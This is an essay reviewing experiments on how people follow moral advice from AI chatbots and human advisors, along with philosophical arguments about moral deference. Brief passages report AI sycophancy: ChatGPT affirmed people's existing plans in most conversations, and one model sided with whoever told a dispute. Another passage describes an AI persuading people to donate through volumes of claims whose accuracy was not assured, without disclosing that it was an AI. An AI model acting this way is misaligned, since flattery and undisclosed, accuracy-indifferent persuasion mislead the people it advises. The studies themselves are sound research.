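The large effect of explanations seems to conflict with experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues, which found that advice worked about as well without reasons. Chance could account for part of the difference, since those experiments had far larger samples. Another possibility is that reasons matter most when a recommendation looks wrong without them.

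Advice to sell a laptop to the highest bidder or to save five lives needs little explanation. In the Moscow study, however, the AI gave answers that most people would reject, and some participants who heard only the brief answers assumed that the system was not fully trained. Those who also heard a justification were more likely to describe the AI as knowledgeable about morality, and one said it had made a case he had considered categorically wrong seem ambiguous. This fits the proposal by Landes and colleagues that people go along with advice that seems good enough. An ethical principle may make a strange answer seem good enough when it otherwise would not.

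This does not show that the principle itself persuaded people. An AI that cites the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen, may sound competent to people who have never heard of the doctrine. The justified answers were also longer than the brief ones, whereas Landes and colleagues kept their passages similar in length. Giving some participants an impressive principle irrelevant to the dilemma would show whether they were evaluating the reasons.

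### Human and AI advisors in disagreement

Wolff's four studies compare one human with one machine, unlike the Moscow experiment, in which a human majority outnumbered the AI. None of the four found a meaningful difference in influence. In the study of reversals, people followed opposing advice 16.7% of the time when it came from a human and 13.1% when it came from ChatGPT. The difference is not significant, but a rough confidence interval runs from 2 points in ChatGPT's favour to 9 in the human's. The repeated null results make a large human advantage unlikely, though the studies could easily have missed a modest one.

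In his third study, participants received advice from a human and an AI at the same time. When both recommended the utilitarian option in a sacrificial dilemma, the odds of choosing it were about eight times the baseline. When the advisors disagreed, neither had a consistent advantage, even though the human's advice came with a photograph. Participants tended to side with the advisor they afterwards rated as more helpful, and with the human if they saw that person as similar to themselves.

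## Effects of AI moral advice on behavior with real stakes

In the studies of trolley problems, everyday dilemmas and chatbot conversations, participants' answers had no real consequences. A few experiments have instead measured what people do after receiving advice when their own money is involved. In one, AI advice made people lie more for profit. In another, talking to an AI had no detectable effect on how much people gave to charity. In a third, an AI raised much more for charity than professional fundraisers did.

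### Lying about a die roll

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023, published in *The Economic Journal* in 2024), Leib, Köbis and colleagues tested whether advice makes people more or less honest. The 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each pip they reported was worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, but the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average means that some people in the group lied.

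Before rolling, most participants read a short piece of advice. The researchers had paid 367 other people to write texts encouraging either honesty or dishonesty, and had then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, to write similar ones. They screened the texts from both sources in the same way and randomly picked 20 of each kind. Some participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice, while others knew only that the two were equally likely. A control group read no advice. These are the results for the control group and for participants who did not know the source:

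| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| To be honest, from the AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| To lie, from the AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.89). Leib and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 15%, which makes the effect sound smaller than it was, because most of the average comes from honest rolling. Reports exceeded the average expected from honest reporting by 0.48 points without advice and by 1.09 points after the AI's advice to lie, so the amount of exaggeration more than doubled.

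Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whoever wrote it. Its largest possible effect was also smaller, since stopping all lying would have lowered the average by only 0.48 points. The confidence interval includes a fall of 0.28 points, so the AI's appeals to honesty could have prevented about half of the exaggeration without the study detecting it.

Participants who were advised to lie did not lie less when told that an AI had written the advice. Their average report was 4.61 when they knew the source and 4.59 when they did not, and the confidence interval suggests that any reduction from disclosure was less than half of the advice's effect. This matters for policy because many proposed rules for AI, including the European Union's, require chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

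It is less certain that people follow advice equally whether a person or an AI wrote it when they know the source. Among participants who knew, the gap between the two kinds of advice was 0.17 points larger when a person had written the advice than when an AI had, with a confidence interval from 0.23 points smaller to 0.58 points larger. The gap for AI advice was only about half a point, so human advice could have had twice the effect.

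Advice to lie for money isn't necessarily moral advice, because it need not include a claim that lying is right. It may still have changed how people saw the lie. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who knew the source rated exaggerating a roll as more justifiable after advice to lie than after advice to be honest (41 versus 28). But they gave these ratings after reporting their own roll, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. Leib and colleagues suggest that the advice itself serves as an excuse, and that advice from an AI can do this just as well as advice from a person.

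Participants had little to gain by lying, since with a one in ten chance of payment, claiming a six instead of a one was worth 25p on average. But Leib and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who lie in this task are also more likely to ride public transport without paying, so the task probably measures more than a willingness to cheat in a survey.

### An advisor modelled on convicted criminals

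People learn little about the quality of advice from knowing that an AI wrote it. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave some participants a much stronger reason for suspicion by describing an AI that imitated the moral judgments of convicted criminals. Participants imagined themselves in a role and received a fixed $1.25 whatever they decided, so their choices were hypothetical, as in the trolley experiments.

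In one scenario, a recruiter has to choose between a friend and a stranger who seems better suited to the job. In the others, a prosecutor decides which of two suspicious firms to raid, and a health official decides who gets the next place on a list for a kidney. An advisor told participants that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they leaned toward choosing the stranger. The three experiments, with 1,593 people in the analysis, compared five advisors:

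| Advisor | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 points |
| AI that imitates impartial humans | 12.8 points |
| AI that works in an unknown way | 11.0 points |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 points |
| AI that imitates convicted criminals | 17.5 points |

Krügel and colleagues found that people ignored a convict's advice, but that advice from an AI imitating convicts influenced them about as much as an impartial human's. They conclude that people trust AI too much.

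The comparison between the convict and the AI is not fully randomised, because the researchers tested the AI first and recruited participants for the convict version afterwards. The first sample was about 40% men and the second 63%. Differences between the samples probably don't explain the result, because controlling for sex, age and several attitudes only reduced the gap between the two advisors from 15.9 to 14.2 points.

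Participants may have had some reason to treat the two advisors differently. A convict offers one person's opinion, whereas the scenario presented the AI as a tool for telling people whether favouring a friend is ethically acceptable, so participants could have assumed that somebody had checked it. Landes and colleagues later found that people also followed sensible advice from a chatbot with a record of absurd answers. Following a dubious advisor had no consequences for participants in either experiment, and they might be more careful if they had a real job to fill.

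### Live conversations about a donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 423 decision-makers entered a real lottery for £97 and had to say in advance how they would divide the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide alone. Participants knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The AI and human advisors received similar instructions, which asked them to give advice but did not favour either giving or keeping the money.

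| Discussed the decision with | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| No one | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences between the groups is statistically significant. The published statistics imply that people who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.60 less than those who decided alone, with a confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to have made people much more generous, but it could have reduced donations by as much as a third. The title's claim that neither kind of advice changes behaviour is stronger than the data support. Maier and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which measures how well the data fit each hypothesis, and describe the evidence for no effect as weak to moderate.

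The comparison with the control group has another weakness. The control group went straight to a final decision, but people who received advice had first stated how much they planned to give, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Their initial plans accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations.

On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated ChatGPT higher than the human advisors for trustworthiness (5.64 against 4.35) and rationality (5.82 against 4.45), and they found its advice more convincing. Myers and Everett had found the opposite preference, but their human advisors were trained experts, and participants read a few sentences from each advisor. In this study, the human advisors were strangers from the same survey platform who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also more likely to share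 facts about the charity and to give reasons for its recommendations.

Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, despite the researchers' assurance. When the analysis left out those who thought they had talked to an AI, trust ratings were similar and there was still no effect on donations. The word "prefer" in the title is a little misleading because each person rated only the advisor they had talked to, rather than choosing between the two kinds.

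The researchers also measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Participants rated how much the advice matched their initial opinion and reassured them about it. ChatGPT scored 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.81 for humans. An analysis of the transcripts found that 87% of AI advisors affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of human advisors.

Both measures count agreement, and an advisor may agree with a plan because it is reasonable. The human advisors weren't much more critical than ChatGPT. They openly challenged the person's plan in only 3% of conversations, and about half of them neither affirmed nor challenged it. ChatGPT may have scored higher partly because it engaged with people's plans while many of the humans said very little. Participants seem to have liked the agreement, since they considered both kinds of advisor less manipulative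 when the advice matched their own view.

### An AI that raised money for charity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a large effect on donations when they told an AI to persuade people. The last of their four experiments compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The 2,888 participants each had a text conversation of about ten minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those in the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

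Compared with the control group, people gave 21p more after talking to Claude (95% confidence interval 17p to 26p) and 7p more after talking to a canvasser (2p to 12p). The paper therefore claims that the AI was more than three times as effective, based on the increases in donations rather than the total amounts raised. That ratio is uncertain, because if the canvassers' true effect was near the top of its range, the AI was only about twice as effective. But there is little doubt that the AI did better, since the confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from 11p to 18p.

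The experiment favored the AI in some ways. The canvassers had to type and could not paste in prepared text or use their voice or appearance. Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the experiment did not test whether they would have donated as much if the AI had identified itself. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

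In the earlier experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, even after the debaters had studied its methods. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, which also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They infer that the AI persuades by supplying more information, whether or not that information is accurate. They did not repeat this test with donations, and they cite their own earlier finding that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

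### Advising, persuading and the choice at stake

Babin and Chauhan (2026) used economic games in *Chatbot or humanaut?*. These are experiments in which players' choices determine how much money they and others receive. According to Maier and colleagues, players preferred human advice, and human advice led them to behave more generously than AI advice did.

| Study | Role of the AI | Form of advice | Decision | Result |
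|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leib and colleagues | Encourage lying or honesty | Written text | Reporting a die roll | More lying after advice to lie |
| Babin and Chauhan | Give advice | One-way | Economic games | Less generosity than after human advice |
| Maier and colleagues | Give advice | Live chat | Dividing a £97 prize | No detectable effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Raise donations | Live chat | Giving from a £1 bonus | Larger donations |

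The results of the two live-chat studies differ by more than chance can explain. Talking to Claude raised donations, measured as a share of the money available, by 17 to 26 percentage points, while talking to ChatGPT changed them by between −11 and +1 points.

The most obvious reason Claude raised donations and ChatGPT did not is that they had different instructions. The researchers told Claude to increase donations by explaining what the money would achieve, whereas ChatGPT only had to give advice, and it mostly supported what people already planned. If one person plans to give £10 and another £50, an advisor who supports both plans will leave the average at £30. The amount of information alone does not explain the difference, because ChatGPT wrote eight times as much as the human advisors and still did not raise donations.

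The instructions probably matter more in a conversation than in a written text, because the advisor can adapt during a conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it named an amount, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. The researchers think it was accommodating the people it talked to, although the model and the human advisors had also read an example in which someone donated £47. In a single written recommendation, the same model might therefore have suggested giving much more. An AI with a fixed goal can adapt in the same way to answer a reluctant donor's objections.

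What people are advised to do also matters. Lying about a die roll was profitable, and many participants may have needed only an excuse to do it. Being honest meant giving up money, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect. But people also gave up money after talking to Claude, so they do not only follow advice that benefits them.

The two donation decisions also differed in cost, because people who gave from the £1 bonus gave up money they already had, while those in the lottery promised money they probably would not win. If there was one winner among the 423 decision-makers, a promise of £10 cost about 2p on average. Many people may have chosen an amount they thought looked fair and seen little reason to change it.

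Economic games differ from both because another player often gains or loses from the decision, so a human advisor may seem a better guide to what people consider fair. Leib and colleagues raised the same possibility in their dice experiment, but only the research budget could lose money there, and they found no clear advantage for human advice. Wolff's results offer some support, since altruistic advice about strangers had more influence when it came from a human, but the dilemmas were hypothetical.

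These explanations are hard to separate because the studies also used different models, charities and participants. A direct test would keep the conversation and the donation the same and randomly assign the AI either to advise people or to persuade them to give.

### Punishment for following advice

People who act on bad advice may also hope that others will blame them less. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether they are right. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 and giving 40 to an organisation that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person to choose either the selfish or the generous option.

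Another 633 people, a representative sample of Americans, then judged these choices. They had 70 points of their own and could spend up to 20 on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. Each evaluator judged every combination of choice and advice. The researchers carried out the punishments for a randomly chosen tenth of the evaluators, so punishing someone could cost real money. This is how much evaluators spent, on average, to punish people who had chosen selfishly:

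| Advice the person had received | From the AI | From a human |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.33 points | 4.35 points |
| To be generous | 6.03 points | 6.21 points |

They spent 5.41 points when the person had received no advice. Selfish advice therefore worked as a partial excuse, reducing the average penalty from about 65p to 52p regardless of its source. Ignoring advice to be generous made the penalty larger.

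This null result is more precise than most on the source of advice. After selfish advice, the confidence interval for the difference in punishment between AI and human advisors extends about a third of a point in either direction, while the advice reduced punishment by about one point. However, evaluators saw the human and AI cases in the same session and may have felt they should treat them alike. They also did not read the advice and knew only which option it recommended. A persuasive argument might have reduced punishment more than a bare recommendation did.

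Evaluators seem to have been lenient partly because they reward people for following advice of any kind. They punished even generous people slightly more if they had ignored a human's selfish advice than if they had received no advice (2.24 points against 1.92). But following advice made a much larger difference to the punishment of selfish choices than of generous ones, so this tendency cannot explain all of the leniency.

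Evaluators considered people who chose selfishly more responsible after following advice from an AI than after following advice from a human, but did not spend more to punish them.

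## Whether moral deference to AI can be legitimate

How much blame people deserve for following bad advice depends partly on whether it was reasonable to rely on the advisor. Philosophers debated this before chatbots gave moral advice, usually taking the advisor to be a friend, a priest or an expert. Pessimists about moral testimony think something is wrong with adopting a moral view on another person's word, even if that person is reliable. Optimists think it is often no worse than taking a doctor's word about an X-ray.

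### Understanding, virtue and authenticity

The best-known example of moral deference comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Paulina Sliwa notes in *Changing Minds and Hearts* that many philosophers find this troubling, though they would see no problem if Eleanor had taken someone's word about the tax code.

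On Hills's account, Eleanor may have gained moral knowledge but lacks moral understanding. If she understood why eating meat is wrong, she could follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She could also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, both for meat and for similar cases. Without this understanding, she might know that eating meat is wrong but not know what to think about wearing leather. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that this account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding.

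Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers ethical questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. He thinks there would be something wrong with depending on it even if everyone knew it was reliable. He doubts that a lack of understanding is the whole problem, and gives two examples. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether causing needless pain is bad and works out the rest himself. Ursula has no theory and cannot explain her actions well, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Urkel has more of what Hills calls understanding, yet Howell finds Ursula more admirable.

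He concludes that deference bypasses a person's character. A generous person believes she should give, wants to give, and feels good about giving. The app can supply the belief without the desire or the feeling. Someone could learn from it that strangers' needs matter as much as his own and remain unmoved. The new belief may also be unconnected to his other beliefs, so that he doesn't notice when they conflict and can't justify it when asked.

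This criticism is of the person rather than the act. Howell accepts that someone with no other easy way to find out what is right should perhaps almost always defer, because otherwise they are likely to do something wrong. Crisp, in *Moral testimony pessimism*, likewise describes the badness of relying on testimony as *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against deferring but can be outweighed by other considerations.

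A further objection is that deference is inauthentic, because someone who takes over another person's moral views is not being true to her own character. Landes and colleagues cite Howell and the philosopher Brick for this objection. The objection's strength depends on how much the person takes from the advisor. If Eleanor's friend knows more about how pigs suffer, Eleanor is relying on her for a fact, which Howell finds unproblematic. A man who asks his priest whether to lie to his parents may already value honesty and respect for parents, and want help weighing them. Howell calls this derivative deference and finds it somewhat troubling. He is most troubled by foundational deference, in which a person adopts a value that does not follow from any he already holds.

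The everyday dilemmas are closest to the priest's case, because people who read about the laptop presumably already cared about both promises and money. But the priest is supposed to weigh the values as the man would, whereas the chatbot gave everyone the same advice. Participants who deferred to it may have kept their own values but adopted someone else's view of how much each one matters.

### Relying on a better judge

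*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that moral deference looks strange only because philosophers choose strange examples. Sliwa describes a couple planning a wedding who wonder whether it would be fair to ask his wealthier parents to contribute more than hers. They ask a friend whose judgment they trust and accept her answer, and most people would see nothing wrong with this.

Tom and Sara have good reason to ask their friend. They will have to pay whatever their parents do not, so self-interest may distort their judgment. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa suggests that people who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice with questions of fairness, and that women may be better than men at recognising sexist remarks.

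Hills would reply that Tom and Sara are taking advice, which they can treat as a guide to their own thinking, whereas Eleanor simply believes what she hears. Sliwa rejects this distinction. If the couple are worried about bias, more thinking may make things worse, because it would give them a chance to talk themselves out of the friend's answer. And people shouldn't simply believe what they hear on other subjects either. A patient whose trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache should weigh that advice against what she knows about cyanide.

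Sliwa explains the troubling cases in other ways. The ethics of eating meat is controversial, and Eleanor would have reached the opposite belief if she had asked an equally sensible friend who disagreed. The owner of a disputed Monet has the same problem when art experts are divided. Controversy can't explain the uncontroversial cases, where Howell thinks deference looks even worse. For those, Sliwa describes a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. His fault is that he needs to ask, but once he has asked, he should take the advice.

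In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people are morally obliged, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes obliged to defer to a moral expert. Suppose a person chooses correctly between two options 70% of the time, and her advisor does so 80% of the time. If she always follows the advisor, she will make 20 mistakes in 100 decisions instead of 30. If their errors are independent, the advisor will be right in 63% of the cases where they disagree (0.24 ÷ 0.38).

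The argument for moral deference is strongest when someone else would bear the consequences of a mistake. A person who insists on thinking for herself may gain moral understanding, but that does not help the person her mistake harms. Pessimists about deference, such as Howell and Crisp, can accept this and still say that something valuable is missing when people defer. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues against Hills that even if relying on moral testimony is less than ideal, people would not necessarily do better to disregard it.

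Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the intermediate view that it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on the basis of testimony, but sometimes reasonable to revise one. Learning that a good judge disagrees with you can be evidence that you have made a mistake, even if it isn't direct evidence about right and wrong. By this standard, participants who had already judged a dilemma could reasonably have changed their judgment after reading the advice, but those who had no view of the trolley problem could not reasonably have formed one from ChatGPT's advice alone.

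### Attitudes to moral testimony outside philosophy

Non-philosophers also feel uneasy about moral deference. According to Landes and colleagues, participants in experiments by Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, and Brick (2024), in *Deference to moral testimony and (in)authenticity*, generally disapproved of relying entirely on other people's moral advice. Some of the resistance to AI moral advice may therefore be resistance to moral advice from anyone. Aharoni and colleagues found that participants had low willingness to ask an AI, but this result is hard to interpret because they did not ask the same question about a human advisor.

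Widespread unease about moral deference does not show that it is wrong. Enoch agrees that there is "something fishy" about it but attributes the feeling to the close connection between moral judgments and emotions. On his account, people who defer may do what they ought to do without the emotional response to the particular wrong that people normally have when they make a moral judgment.

Lay attitudes toward moral deference make it possible to judge people by their own standards. In the last experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rejected the idea that a chatbot's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer. If the recommendation changed their answer anyway, they did something they did not endorse, whichever philosophers are right about deference. But people can disapprove of relying completely on advice and still give it some weight, and the average shift in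 that experiment was small.

### Artificial moral advisors and indifference to truth

Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), in *The artificial moral advisor*, connect AI advice to the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is fully informed and impartial. Landes and colleagues count them among those who would give such advice a large or even overriding role in people's moral decisions. Supporters of artificial moral advisors tend to emphasise better outcomes and more reliable decisions, since humans are often ill-informed, tired or partial to their friends and a well-designed machine need not be.

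This resembles Sliwa's argument that people should ask for advice when they suspect their own judgment is biased. Tom and Sara need a friend who does not share their interest in a cheaper wedding. Even without interests of its own, a chatbot would be little help to them if it tended to side with whoever was telling the story. At least one model in the tests of consistency did this in almost half of the disputes it judged from both sides.

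A more basic objection is that LLMs do not care whether their advice is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) uses "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide it. Landes and colleagues agree that LLMs generate statistically likely text without any commitment to truth or other values, and consider deference to them particularly inappropriate for that reason. They add that this lack of commitment doesn't matter if people evaluate the reasons themselves, since a bad source can still provide good reasons.

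A source's indifference to truth isn't enough to rule out relying on it. A thermometer is indifferent to the temperature, and people rightly rely on it because they have evidence that it is accurate. The objection is more convincing as a point about what evidence people need. A friend's concern for getting the answer right is some reason to expect her to think carefully and admit when she is unsure, whereas the evidence for relying on an LLM has to come from how it performs.

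The reply about reasons is also limited, because a person can judge for herself whether a fair price matters more than a promise, but not whether the chatbot's factual claims are true. If it tells her that old laptops like this one sell for $300 everywhere, she is relying on it for that claim however carefully she weighs the argument. She also can't weigh a consideration that the chatbot leaves out and she doesn't think of herself.

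### Conditions for legitimate deference

Even optimists about moral testimony don't defend trusting every source. Sliwa argues against the principle that moral testimony is problematic even when a person knows her source is reliable, and Enoch defends deferring to an expert. Their arguments suggest four conditions that a person should meet when she defers to an AI on a moral question.

The first is that the advisor is reliable on questions of that kind and more likely than the person to be right. Enoch's argument depends on this, because deferring to a worse judge increases the risk of doing wrong.

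The second condition is that the person has evidence of this reliability. If Eleanor picks the right friend by luck, her belief may be true, but she had no more reason to hold it than to hold the opposite. Howell warns against setting this standard too high. If people had to establish that a source was reliable before learning anything from it, they would need another source to do that, and so on. People ask strangers for directions and believe them unless something seems wrong. A sensible version of the condition therefore requires some general reason to trust the source and no strong, unanswered reason to doubt it.

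The third condition is that the person's reliance responds to the evidence. Someone who would follow an advisor just as closely after learning that it was incompetent isn't using her evidence, even if the advisor happens to be good. Sliwa's patient meets this condition when she refuses the cyanide despite her general trust in the doctor.

The fourth is that the person knows she is relying on the advisor. Sliwa describes taking advice as acknowledging that somebody else is better placed to judge. A person who doesn't know she is relying on an advisor has no reason to check the advisor's reliability, or to reconsider her view if the advisor turns out to be wrong. She may also count the same advice twice. If two flatmates unknowingly take their view of a dispute from the same chatbot and then discover that they agree, each will treat the other's opinion as independent support.

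### How the experiments bear on each condition

These conditions apply only to people who deferred, and on Howell's definition, whether someone deferred depends on what sustains their belief. Most of the experiments measured judgments within minutes of the advice, too soon to tell what would sustain them. Researchers could test this by telling some participants a week later that a coin toss had decided which option the chatbot recommended. Those who had deferred should then lose confidence in their new view, while those who had accepted the chatbot's reasons should mostly keep it.

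Experiments on how advice influences people can't establish whether an advisor is reliable, because the researchers usually decided what it would recommend. Blind comparisons measure how good the advice seems to readers. Researchers could count a model's mistakes on questions where the right answer is obvious, but people need advice least on those questions.

Consistency tests can set an upper limit on a model's reliability even when we don't know which verdicts are right. If a proportion *f* of verdicts change between morally equivalent versions of a story, the average error rate across the two versions must be at least *f*/2, because at least one verdict in each changed pair is wrong. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, retelling everyday conflicts changed 24.3% of verdicts. If the retelling made no moral difference, at least 12% of the verdicts were wrong, so the models were right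 at most 88% of the time, and possibly much less. Deciding whether anyone should defer to them would also require knowing how often people get such cases wrong.

**Evidence of reliability.** Participants usually knew little more about the AI than its name. In two experiments they also had reason to distrust it, because it imitated convicted criminals or had just recommended interpretive dance. A regular user may know more. Howell points out that a person can test an advisor on moral questions she can answer competently herself, then rely on it for others. This works well if competence on easy questions carries over to harder ones, as it often does with people. It is riskier with LLMs, because rewording a familiar question can change their answers.

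The results on responsiveness are worse for the defender of deference. Neither the AI's link to criminals nor its record of absurd answers detectably reduced its influence. But people turned against advice that appealed to fortune-telling squirrels, much as Sliwa's patient rejects the cyanide. They seem to respond to evidence in the answer itself but neglect evidence about its source.

Checking whether advice seems good enough may suffice if wrong answers usually look worse than right ones, but Wolff's results suggest that they often don't. On the same dilemmas, participants were more selfish after selfish advice and less selfish after altruistic advice than people who received no advice. At most one of two opposite recommendations can be right, so if people were checking the advice, wrong advice was passing the check, whichever option was right.

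**Awareness.** In the first trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, participants as a group could not tell what they would have thought without the advice. In the last experiment by Landes and colleagues, most participants said the advice had not affected them. Some were probably right, but at least some people who changed their judgment seem not to have known why. If they were deferring, they would fail the awareness condition.

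### Comparison with human advisors

Defenders of AI advice can reply that people treat human advisors in much the same way. In most of the experiments, advice shifted people's judgments by similar amounts whether it was labeled as human or AI, though many of the studies were too small to rule out a modest advantage for humans. People have also kept following human advisors without properly accounting for how often those advisors were wrong. If the fault lies in how people use advice, blaming chatbots for it would be unfair.

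The main exception is the experiment in which people ignored a convict but followed an AI that imitated convicts. If that result holds up in a fully randomised study, people are better at discounting a bad human advisor than a bad AI.

Even if people defer equally to AI and human advisors, their deference may still be a mistake, though not one specific to AI. A pessimist about moral deference can say that people should defer less to humans too, while an optimist can apply the same four conditions to both. The experiments also provide little evidence about the human advisors people usually have, because the human was typically a stranger described to participants in one sentence. Someone who asks an old friend for advice has often seen her deal with difficult people, keep secrets and admit mistakes, which is evidence that she is reliable. Participants have no such evidence about someone described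 only as "a moral advisor".

### Deference and unaided judgment

Another reply is that deference might improve people's judgments even if they defer carelessly. Without a chatbot, people often wouldn't reflect carefully, and someone who wants the money might just decide quickly. Howell says that young children must defer to become moral agents, and that a sociopath often should defer. He also describes Gary, who looks up every moral question because he wants to act rightly and doubts his ability to work out how. Howell finds Gary troubling but also rather responsible.

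Whether advice improves judgment overall depends on how often it is right and how strongly people respond to right and wrong advice. Suppose that a proportion *a* of the advice is right, that right advice improves judgments by an amount *g*, and that wrong advice worsens them by an amount *h*:

average improvement = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *h*

This is positive only if *a* is greater than *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*). If people are equally ready to adopt right and wrong advice, *g* is proportional to the share of people who would otherwise be wrong, and *h* to the share who would otherwise be right. The threshold then equals how often people are right on their own. So an advisor that is right more often than they are will improve their judgments, even if they know nothing about the advisor and don't notice its influence.

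People may not follow good and bad moral advice equally readily. In the dice experiment by Leib and colleagues, AI advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points, while AI advice to be honest had no detectable effect and is unlikely to have lowered it by more than 0.28. Even if advice to be honest lowered reports by the full 0.28 points, at least 69% of the advice would have to encourage honesty (0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.28)) to avoid making people less honest overall. If it has no effect, any advice to lie would do harm. This calculation applies to only one temptation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI could persuade people to give money away. But it shows that an advisor can give good advice most of the time and still make people behave worse.

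Better judgments would also leave the pessimists' objections unanswered, because someone could make fewer mistakes and understand less about why they were mistakes. The trolley and everyday-dilemma experiments measured people's verdicts and their opinions of the advice, which reveal little about understanding in Hills's sense. Researchers could use her list of abilities to measure it. After giving participants advice on the laptop dilemma, they could ask them to explain the verdict in their own words and then judge a similar case, such as a promise to sell a car to a neighbour. If these participants did no worse than those who had worked the problem out alone, it would be harder to claim that deference reduces understanding, at least after one piece of advice.

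### Empirical findings and moral premises

Lillehammer argues in *Moral Testimony, Moral Virtue, and the Value of Autonomy* that whether moral testimony is legitimate is as much a moral or political question as a question about knowledge, and that the answer depends partly on contingent facts. The experiments supply some of those facts, but several conclusions people might draw from them also need a moral premise, a standard of reasonable belief or further evidence.

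| Conclusion | Support from the experiments | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An advisor's poor record often fails to reduce its influence | Fairly strong, from a few studies | Replication with less obvious errors |
| People who follow such an advisor are unreasonable | Partial | A standard for when to believe a source, and evidence that they were deferring |
| The advice made people's judgments worse | The direction of the shift, where there was a baseline | A view about which option is right |
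| Deference reduces moral understanding | Little, since researchers mostly measured verdicts | Tests of people's ability to explain and apply what they believe |
| People should not defer to chatbots on moral questions | Relevant but far from sufficient | A judgment about how much understanding and character matter compared with avoiding mistakes |

Krügel and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT corrupts moral judgment is an example of the third conclusion. It depends on whether pushing the stranger is wrong, which is disputed. The dice experiment relies on the premise that people shouldn't lie for money, which is much easier to accept.

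Pessimists and optimists disagree about the last conclusion, but they may agree about many individual cases. For example, both would object, for different reasons, if a participant saw AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance and then leaned toward selling the laptop simply because AdviceAI advised it. The pessimist would say that she had not made up her own mind, and the optimist that she had no reason to think AdviceAI a better judge than herself. Neither could accuse her of deferring if the advice had merely reminded her how useful $100 would be and she had given the money more weight for that reason.

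## Risks of moral deference to AI and the remedies proposed

Someone who defers too readily to a chatbot over one quarrel may do little harm, but the habit matters more if millions of people share it. Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, but the main surveys and usage studies don't count moral questions separately, so it is unknown how much of that advice is moral.

### How many people ask for advice and follow it

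Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. Only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, according to a summary by the United Nations University, but that is still about 48 million messages a day out of the more than 2.5 billion the summary reports. Some moral questions, such as how to tell a friend you would rather not lend her money, probably also count as practical guidance.

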